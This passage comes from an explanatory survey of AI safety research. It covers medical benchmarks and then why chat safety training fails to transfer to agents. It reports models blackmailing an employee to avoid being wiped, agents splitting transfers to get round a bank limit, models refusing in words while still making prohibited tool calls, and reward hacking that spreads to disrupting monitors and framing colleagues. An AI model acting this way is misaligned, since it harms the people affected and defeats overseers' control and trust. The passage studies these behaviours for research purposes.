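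Rubrics like these show a developer what an answer got wrong, which a preference label can't do. But because the points are added together, an answer can partly make up for omitting emergency advice by meeting several less important criteria. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, limits this by giving no credit to an answer that covers fewer than 10. Averages on HealthBench can also mislead. The survey reports that the best models doubled their scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

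Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and nearly all cases were judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. Disagreement was most common for seeking context (30.0 percent), followed by emergency referrals (25.8 percent), the two areas in which the survey found models unreliable.

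This disagreement limits how well anyone can show a substitute to work. If two physicians give opposite verdicts, no judge can agree with both. A judge that matched both physicians on every undisputed case would still match only one of them on each disputed case:

highest possible agreement = 0.775 × 1 + 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.89

Physicians marked 77.0 percent of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77 percent of their verdicts. The useful range of agreement is therefore only 77 to 89 percent. Two judges that differ only on the disputed cases would look equally good, even if one were right every time.

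HealthBench used a stricter measure, macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, so always answering "met" scores poorly. As the grader, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Agreement between the model and physicians was about as high as agreement among physicians, and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the model's apparent shortfall largely to the physicians' own disagreement. A developer can fairly conclude that the grader behaves like another physician from the panel, but it remains unknown whether the grader is right where the panel is divided.

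Choosing better physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of split verdicts by only 0.06 percentage points.

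Better-written cases would reduce disagreement among physicians a little. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty made almost no difference, at 13.4 percent. Two physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed, but if the conversation doesn't mention the patient's age, each has to assume one. Even so, these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own grading, which couldn't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice.

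### Value priorities in clinical dilemmas

HealthBench mostly tests whether an answer meets a stated standard. But physicians can agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about what to do. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, May 2026) presents 50 dilemmas of this kind. In one, a physician has to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which may prevent harm but overrides the patient's wishes.

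The team compared 12 language models with 25 US physicians. Each physician answered every case once, and each model answered every case ten times. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70 percent of the physicians' votes, and the typical level of disagreement was equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. The models were far more consistent. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases, and its consistency was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were.

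That comparison is a little unfair to the models. Asking one model ten times is more like asking one physician ten times than asking a panel, and a single physician might be just as consistent. The worry is that when many patients all use one model, they don't get the range of views they would get from different physicians.

To estimate which values were behind the choices, Chandak and colleagues marked whether each option promotes (+1), violates (−1) or doesn't affect (0) each of four principles of medical ethics. These are autonomy, or respecting the patient's wishes; beneficence, or acting in the patient's interest; nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm; and justice. Then they fitted:

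log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

Each Δ is the mark for option 1 minus the mark for option 2. If option 1 respects the patient's wishes and option 2 overrides them, Δ_A is 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who regularly chooses the option that respects the patient's wishes gets a large w_A. The team converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

Eight of the 12 models fell within the range around the physicians' pooled priorities that included 95 percent of individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 percent of the weight, while the physicians gave it 43.7 percent. That difference could be serious for a dying patient who wants to stop treatment.

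However, the exact shares depend on which physicians marked the options. When other physicians marked them again, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, although the order of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The physicians were also unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centers, so they don't represent the profession or its patients.

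In these cases, a single preference label hides the disagreement among physicians. If 18 physicians choose one option and 7 choose the other, a majority label records only the majority's choice, and a reward model trained on it learns to treat the minority view as a mistake. Hiring more physicians would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it.

### Practice on simulated patients

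A conversation with a patient also tests whether the model asks the right questions. Real consultations are hard to use for training, so *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on conversations with simulated patients. Both the trained model and the simulated patients were Gemini 3.5 Flash.

One simulated patient is a 33-year-old woman whose lips are swollen because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks earlier. She is instructed to say only that she takes a blood pressure pill unless the doctor asks which one. In a sample run, the policy asked which pill, identified the reaction, and recommended that she get emergency care and stop the drug.

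The training set had about 57,000 invented cases. Most were ordinary consultations, 5,000 hid a crucial fact, and 2,583 were adversarial, with patients who might play down an emergency or resist advice. At the end of each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the conversation and the paperwork against the known diagnosis, with the following reward:

reward = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 each for history-taking, communication, documentation and style) − penalties

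Each component lies between 0 and 1, and the penalties are capped at 3. Missing a warning sign in an adversarial case carries a 3-point penalty, which cancels the score of an otherwise perfect consultation. By contrast, an answer in HealthBench can make up for such a lapse with points earned elsewhere.

On 200 new adversarial cases, the share with a good list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one rose from 81.0 percent before training to 88.0 percent after. On ordinary cases, it rose from 86.4 to 88.4 percent. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that these results mainly show that the policy learned what training rewarded, because the same automated rubric graded the cases and supplied the reward.

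| Failure on adversarial cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took a contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The trained model scored 88 percent on diagnosis but still missed a warning sign in almost a third of these cases. A developer who looked only at the diagnosis score would badly overestimate the model's safety.

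Tests outside the training setup are better evidence of transfer. On 300 cases from oncology, a specialty the training never covered, the trained model did better overall in 42.9 percent of cases and worse in 18.6 percent, but did not differ significantly in safety and triage. On a benchmark of patients who return for three visits, its score for management reasoning rose from 80.1 to 88.4 percent, while its score for diagnosis and management barely changed.

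On AgentClinic, an outside benchmark with its own simulated patients, scores rose 4.2 points on exam-style cases and 6.5 points on cases based on hospital records, but neither gain was statistically significant. On CRAFT-MD, another outside benchmark, accuracy rose from 58.1 to 62.8 percent when the model had to question the patient and name the diagnosis itself. When it had the full case and a list of options, accuracy went from 94.2 to 93.7 percent. One would expect this if the training improved how the model gathers information and added little medical knowledge, though Liévin and colleagues report that these gains were not significant either.

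Physicians also compared the two models' consultations in 97 cases written by clinicians, without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6 percent of cases overall and in 90.7 percent for the completeness of its questions. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred it in 42.3 percent, saw no difference in 54.6 percent and preferred the original in 3.1 percent. Physicians preferred the trained model much more often overall than on safety, which is a good reason to ask about safety separately. The safety result is still encouraging, and it doesn't depend on the automated grader, which Liévin and colleagues found was biased toward the trained model.

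### Intensive care and the limits of the record

*RealICU* (2026) questions the use of hospital records as an inexpensive source of expert judgment in intensive care. The records show what clinicians did for real patients, but these clinicians act under time pressure and with incomplete information, so the recorded action may not have been the best one. A model trained to imitate the records would also learn the clinicians' mistakes.

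*RealICU* uses labels from senior physicians who reviewed the cases in hindsight. Models have to judge whether a patient is improving, stable or getting worse, identify the acute problems, recommend actions for the next hour, and name actions that could be harmful. They must support each answer with evidence from the record. Leading models showed a trade-off between recall and safety. They also showed anchoring bias, a tendency to stick with an early impression when later evidence suggests otherwise. A structured memory helped models with long records but didn't make them safe enough to support decisions.

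A physician who has seen how a case unfolded can recognize a bad decision more easily, but may also blame a reasonable decision for an unlucky result. The record contains only what happened under the treatment the patient received, so the reviewers still have to estimate what another treatment would have done.

Neither ResidencyRL nor RealICU tests whether patients do better when a model advises them or their doctors. In ResidencyRL, the model never examines anyone or sees whether its treatment worked. Clinicians said nearly all the simulated conversations seemed realistic, but that doesn't establish that real patients would disclose the same things. RealICU uses data from real patients, but their treatment was over before any model saw it. Neither study tests whether judgment learned from general chat carries over to medicine, because ResidencyRL used medical training from the start and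 RealICU only evaluates existing models.

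## Where safety training on conversations fails in agents

Developers do much of their safety training on conversations, partly because a person can judge a reply in minutes but may need hours to judge a long agent run. They then give the same model tools and rely on it to keep refusing harmful requests. Experiments since 2024 show that refusals often carry over to tool use only in part, and that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicts what it will do with a tool.

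### What changes when a model can act

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number. Another user makes the same request to an agent with a web browser and includes an address to send the email to. The agent's input now also contains tool descriptions and web page contents. The request is just as harmful and should also be refused, so the change in format is a covariate shift.

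Conversation training also leaves out decisions about tools. Labels that compare two replies can teach a model which text is better, but they don't cover the choice between two tool calls, or between making a call and making none. Longer runs add situations that few conversations contain. For example, an agent may discover at step 80 that it exposed private data at step 12.

The absence of a user can cause a labeling-rule shift, meaning that the right answer changes. In a conversation, a person reads each reply before anything happens, so a sensible guess about an unclear request does little damage. An agent working alone may act on its guess before anyone sees it, so it should often stop and ask instead.

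Safety training on conversations can fail when harm comes from actions instead of words. If someone with a full disk asks how to free up space, a chat labeler may reasonably prefer the reply with the most direct deletion command. But an agent that can run the command should first find out which files matter.

### The same requests in chat and in a browser

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of whether refusals transfer from chat to browser agents. They collected 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent and paired each with a chat request that had the same meaning. The browser versions added only details the agent needed, such as a recipient's address. For 77 of the tasks, the team built imitation websites so that agents could post and send things without harming anyone. If an agent attempted a harmful task, they counted it as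 a safety failure even if the agent didn't complete the task.

Without any attack, GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 tasks in chat and 74 as a browser agent. The other seven models attempted 1 to 23 in chat and 10 to 67 as agents. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, also found systematically higher refusal rates in chat on similar tasks, and suggested that refusal training may have focused on chat.

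Kumar and colleagues changed several things at once, including the tools, the web pages and the details of the request, so their comparison shows that refusals failed to transfer but not which change was responsible. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to isolate the effect of tools by keeping the prompts and rules the same. Their models worked for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger transfer to get around the limit.

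Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave a reply that broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted a prohibited transfer in 12 to 85 percent of cases, depending on how the request was framed, and in 63 percent of the plainest cases. In one example, when asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction, the chatbot cited the limit and refused, while the agent made two transfers of $1,000. Mistral 7B with tools followed the rules in every plain case but broke them in 76 percent of ambiguous ones. Without tools, up to 18 percent of its replies broke the rules.

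These rates aren't fully comparable, because a chatbot can only give bad advice about a transfer, while an agent can make the transfer. The study also covers only one task and two models that are now old. Still, Llama 3.1 could state the rule correctly in chat and break it minutes later when using a tool, so a lack of knowledge about the rule doesn't explain the failures.

Newer models may do better, but most public comparisons are between a model and its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, though it also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic rates Claude Opus 5 as comparable to or better than Opus 4.8 across its agentic safety tests. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. These comparisons suggest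 steady or improving behavior in agents, but they don't pair each agent task with a chat version, so they don't measure how much of the gap remains.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

A model can also refuse a request and still carry it out in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in six models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. The models had mock tools that returned invented private data in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, of which two were plain requests and five used known techniques for getting around safety training.

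A program checked every tool call against a list of prohibited actions, and a separate check looked for a refusal in the model's final message. Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. The neutral version contained an instruction to use the tools to help the user, and the safety version added an instruction to verify that each action was authorized before calling a tool.

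| Model | No prohibited call, neutral prompt | No prohibited call, safety prompt | Refusal plus prohibited call, neutral prompt | Refusal plus prohibited call, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

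With the safety prompt, 219 runs (about 5 percent) still combined a written refusal with a prohibited call. Under a third system prompt, which encouraged the models to use tools freely, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but made a prohibited call in 211 of them (79 percent). Claude made a prohibited call in 7 percent of the runs where it refused in writing. A developer who read only GPT-5.2's final messages would have counted all 266 runs as safe.

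The contradiction is sometimes less serious than it sounds, because the refusal check covered only the last message, after all the tool calls had finished. A model might open a patient's records, read them and then decline to pass them on. That is better than leaking them, but opening the records without permission is already a violation in a hospital.

Claude's high scores came largely from not using tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided prohibited calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgment. That seems a little harsh, since making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and counting only runs with calls excludes the cases where a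 model behaved best. But the scores are a poor measure of how well Claude chooses between a safe call and an unsafe one.

Software that blocked prohibited calls reduced leaks of private data for all six models. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls, though the study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points.

Because most of those scenarios used attack techniques, they don't show how often refusals fail on plain requests. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, provide better evidence on that. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and a version for a model with tools. They then took only the requests that a model had refused in chat and calculated:

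divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call, a divergence of 52 percent. Divergence was 29 percent for Mistral 7B, 23 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 13 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 10 percent for Command R 7B. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so their chat refusal rates did not predict that Qwen's divergence would be more than twice Llama's. Command R's divergence was low partly because it rarely used tools. It called one on 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

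Instructions to be careful helped some models much more than others. They reduced Gemma's divergence from 25 to 3 percent, but Qwen's only from 63 to 39 percent.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In chat, a model's internal activations differ in a consistent direction between harmful and benign requests, and earlier work had linked this direction to refusal. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when the model had tools. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76 to 86 percent of the time.

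Restoring the weak signal to its chat level prevented only 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four of the models, which suggests that the weak signal was not the only cause. It prevented 90 percent in Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the runs that improved, the model made no call instead of a safer one, so the signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than how carefully it acts.

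The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, which the chat versions didn't, so some of the divergence may come from the wording rather than the tools themselves.

### When refusal training does carry over

These results are for finished models, whose developers may have trained them on far more than chat refusals. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested directly whether refusal training carries over to tool use. They took seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and added refusal training that contained no tool calls. They gave each model one tool, which fetched a web page, and measured whether it would fetch a relevant page for each of 296 harmful requests.

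Fetching a page does no damage by itself, but on average across the models, 74.5 percent of the responses that followed a fetch were harmful. About a third of the fetches came with a written refusal in the same turn.

The training set contained only 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. None of the harmful requests appeared in the test. After training, the rate of harmful fetches fell in three models, by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. These models still fetched pages for 95 to 99 percent of benign requests, so they hadn't simply stopped using the tool.

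This is the clearest evidence, though limited, that training on text alone can improve decisions about tools. The three models had fetched pages for 70 to 90 percent of the harmful requests before training, so even the two that improved most still fetched pages for more than a quarter of them afterward. The training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four models. Llama 3.2 3B fetched pages for only 81 percent of benign requests, two models stopped fetching pages, and Qwen 2.5 7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings, so different settings might have worked better for these four.

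The results also show why a test of agents should cover their answers as well as their tool calls. Mistral 7B fetched a page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2 percent of all its responses were harmful.

### Misbehavior that begins in coding tasks

Agent training can introduce new problems as well as expose gaps in old training. It can teach a model to reward hack, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A coding model might end a test program early so that it registers as success. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reported that models that learned to do this in Anthropic's coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

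The experiment started with a pretrained model, which learned about possible hacks either from its instructions or from additional training on invented documents that described them. The model was then trained on coding tasks where the hacks worked, and six tests checked for misbehavior outside coding. In this case, the model learned something in the source domain that its developer didn't want, and that carried over beyond coding.

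It was unclear whether the result would hold elsewhere, because outsiders had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents in one version and described the hacks in the prompt in the other.

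When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. Misbehavior outside coding was much less consistent. The table shows results for the document-trained Olmo models, each trained twice.

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
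|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. A developer who had asked the first Olmo 7B model only alignment questions would have seen a misbehavior rate of 5.5 percent and missed the 65 percent rate. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open or smaller models may generally show little change on question-based tests.

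The replication only partly supports Anthropic's main claim. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly toward misbehavior in a comparison run where the hacks didn't work, so hacking may not explain all of its score. Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model behaved worse after reading the documents, before any practice on coding tasks, which hadn't happened in Anthropic's experiment. Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter grader, which counted only clear ill intent as misbehavior. They didn't follow the coding practice with safety training on conversations, so their results don't show whether such training would have removed the problem.

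### Safety training on agent tasks

Developers can instead train for safety on agent tasks. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether the benefit survives later training for helpfulness. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose.

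AI evaluators scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. One evaluator gave the open models, without Plaut's training, average safety scores between 1.2 and 1.8, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. Plaut found that the open models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. In the metformin case, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose of 1,500 milligrams and entered it in the record. The developers of the four models Plaut later trained had already given them safety training, so these results are further evidence that such training may not carry over to complex agent tasks.

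He then trained these four models on preference labels derived from the evaluators' scores. After safety training, Qwen asked the user for the missing dose. To measure how much of the improvement survived later helpfulness training, Plaut used:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

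For example, suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training, 1.5 after helpfulness training, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The model trained on both keeps 0.84 of the 1.0-point difference between the first two scores, so persistence is 84 percent, which was also the average across the four models. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of its gains survived safety training. One evaluator scored the models during training and a different one scored them on new tasks during testing, so the models weren't just pleasing a particular grader.

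But across all the training runs, models that became safer also became less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both at once. Some examples in his training data were both safe and helpful, for instance because the agent looked up the missing information before acting, but none of his trained models reliably learned to do this. He also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo any effects of the safety training.

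In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found much less persistence. They trained models to imitate successful runs of harmless web-browsing or coding tasks, then tested them on ordinary and harmful tasks. Each cell in the table shows the rate before and after training.

| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
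|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Part of the increase in completed harmful tasks is probably due to greater skill. Qwen refused more web tasks after training, yet it completed four times as many harmful ones. Skill is a less likely explanation for Llama's coding results, because its success on ordinary tasks didn't change while its refusals nearly disappeared.

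The trained Llama web agent could still refuse. When Hahm and colleagues made it begin every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks. But it also completed fewer than half as many ordinary ones, so this fix isn't usable as it stands.

General safety tests may not reveal which kinds of agent training are dangerous. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning on several sets of agent data, including benign ones, worsened results on general tests such as WMDP and TruthfulQA by similar amounts. But the models differed clearly in how much they misbehaved in agentic tests.

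Plaut's and Hahm's results are compatible, because the two studies differ in at least three ways. Plaut's safety training used the same kind of agent tasks as the later helpfulness training, while Hahm and colleagues started with whatever safety training the developers had provided. Plaut trained on preferences and kept each model close to its previous version, while Hahm and colleagues trained theirs to imitate successful runs. Plaut also measured how careful models were with mostly legitimate requests, rather than whether they refused harmful ones. Safety training on agent tasks may explain Plaut's better result, but so could either of the other differences. A fairer test would give two copies of a model equal amounts of safety training, one on conversations and one on agent tasks, and then put both through the same agentic fine-tuning.

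## Training general traits and reasons instead of matching examples

An agent can meet more kinds of situations than developers can write examples for, so training on agent tasks also leaves gaps. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each tried to fill these gaps by training on general traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, or on the reasons one action is better than another. Both reported that a small amount of such data improved behavior in settings very different from the training data. These are some of the most encouraging results on transfer between distant domains, but most come from the companies' own models and tests.

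### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas in which AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly. In one, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot evaluation because it offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

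*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the behavior of the Claude 4 models. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. The team concluded that the gap was mainly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat.

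The team thinks that where safety data is missing, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI, much of which comes from science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to the Claude character, so that behavior carried over less well to a story about another AI.

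The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. Kutasov and colleagues report that behavior improved during reinforcement learning, even in a comparison model trained without their new data. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. The result makes it less likely that safety training rewarded blackmail, but it is only weak evidence about side effects of training in coding or other skills.

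### Training on near-copies of the test

The team tried the most direct remedy first. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, such as by sabotaging a rival AI. An LLM judge picked out about 10,000 runs in which the AI resisted, and the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. Average misbehavior on three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

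Choosing the runs with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe this model was poor at judging what an AI should do in such a situation. If so, the reward model failed outside its source domain.

For the next version, the team generated new responses using a temporary instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The AI resisted temptation in both versions, but it devoted more of the new responses to its ethical reasons. In one, it notes that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to object openly to the unfair comparison behind the dilemma. Training on these responses cut misbehavior to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1 percent.

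These low rates were partly misleading, because training on near-copies did not reduce misbehavior on Anthropic's broader automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If a developer trains a model on near-copies of a test, the test may no longer detect a problem that the model still has.

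### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The team then looked for training data that differed from the test. In their "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more than 10 percent of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and asks what caused an automated response to cut off 47,000 customers in 2019. It also raises the option of automating only low-impact defenses that operators can easily reverse.

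| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, AI resists and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, user messages not rewritten | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | – | 19% |

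Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from near-copies. It also produced the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated tests, where the near-copies had helped little. The advice conversations were chat data that never put the AI itself in a dilemma, yet they improved its behavior as an agent.

That success depended on a rewriting step, as the last row of the table shows. Claude drafted each advice response with the help of a temporary instruction, and then a fresh copy of Claude rewrote the draft to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewrite, misbehavior stayed at 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. Rewriting the users' messages made no clear difference.

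Advice conversations with first-draft answers did much worse than near-copies with reasoned answers, so having users ask for advice was not enough by itself. But the near-copies got the temporary instruction and no rewrite, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 28-fold saving came from the change of domain rather than from better-written answers.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. The reasons they refer to are in the explanation a user can read, because they had switched off the model's private reasoning. Rewriting the answers may also have improved them in other ways, such as tone or the recommended action, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the reasons.

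### Tools the model never needed

A simpler change to Anthropic's existing safety tasks also helped. These tasks mostly consisted of a harmful request in chat, with a short system prompt or none. The team added tool descriptions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the user's request unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and a person was always present in the conversation.

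When the team mixed these tasks into reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on the honeypots than with the plain chat tasks alone. The team calls the effect substantial in the study's introduction but small but significant in the detailed results. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could be responsible. Even a small gain is useful here because the additions make the inputs look more like an agent's without anyone having to review an agent's run.

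### OpenAI's beneficial traits

OpenAI tested a similar idea, but rewarded a model's responses instead of giving it responses to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) listed 15 traits they wanted, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, which means staying open to correction and shutdown. They had a language model write realistic conversations that test each trait in 12 domains. A conversation about planning for things going wrong might involve a patient coming off a medication, or an engineer installing a risky firmware update. The reward depended on criteria for a good response that were specific to each conversation.

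The team replaced 5 percent of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with a baseline trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on only the standard mix. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

The team also ran 53 evaluations that other researchers or OpenAI teams had built independently, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant. The other 20 differences could be noise. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't identify the three regressions, which is unfortunate because a loss on a test of dangerous medical errors would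 matter far more than a loss on a test of unnecessary questions.

### Health without the rest, and the rest without health

The 12 domains are so broad that many of the 53 evaluations resemble something in the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained two more models on narrower data.

For one model, the 5 percent consisted only of health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The average gain was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements were significant, and so was one regression. The table shows four of the results, where higher scores are better.

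| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only model | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% | Yes |
| Alignment questions | 94.0% | 98.3% | Yes |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% | No |

The coding result is the most surprising, because conversations about symptoms don't involve software tests. It also shows most clearly how much remained to fix, since a score of 40 percent is still poor.

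For the other model, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the trait data. The model still improved across ten health and mental health evaluations, including some that use physicians' rubrics. They describe its gains as similar to those of the model trained on all 12 domains, which improved on nine of the ten evaluations, seven of them significantly.

Jagadeesh and colleagues mention, however, that OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training, and the experiment left health out of only the trait conversations. This second model had therefore already learned about medicine. As with OpenAI's news summaries, only the feedback came from another domain. This suggests that a model trained to be careful and truthful outside medicine can apply that behavior to medical knowledge it already has, but the result gives no reason to think the method would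 supply missing knowledge.

### How much of the gain is refusal

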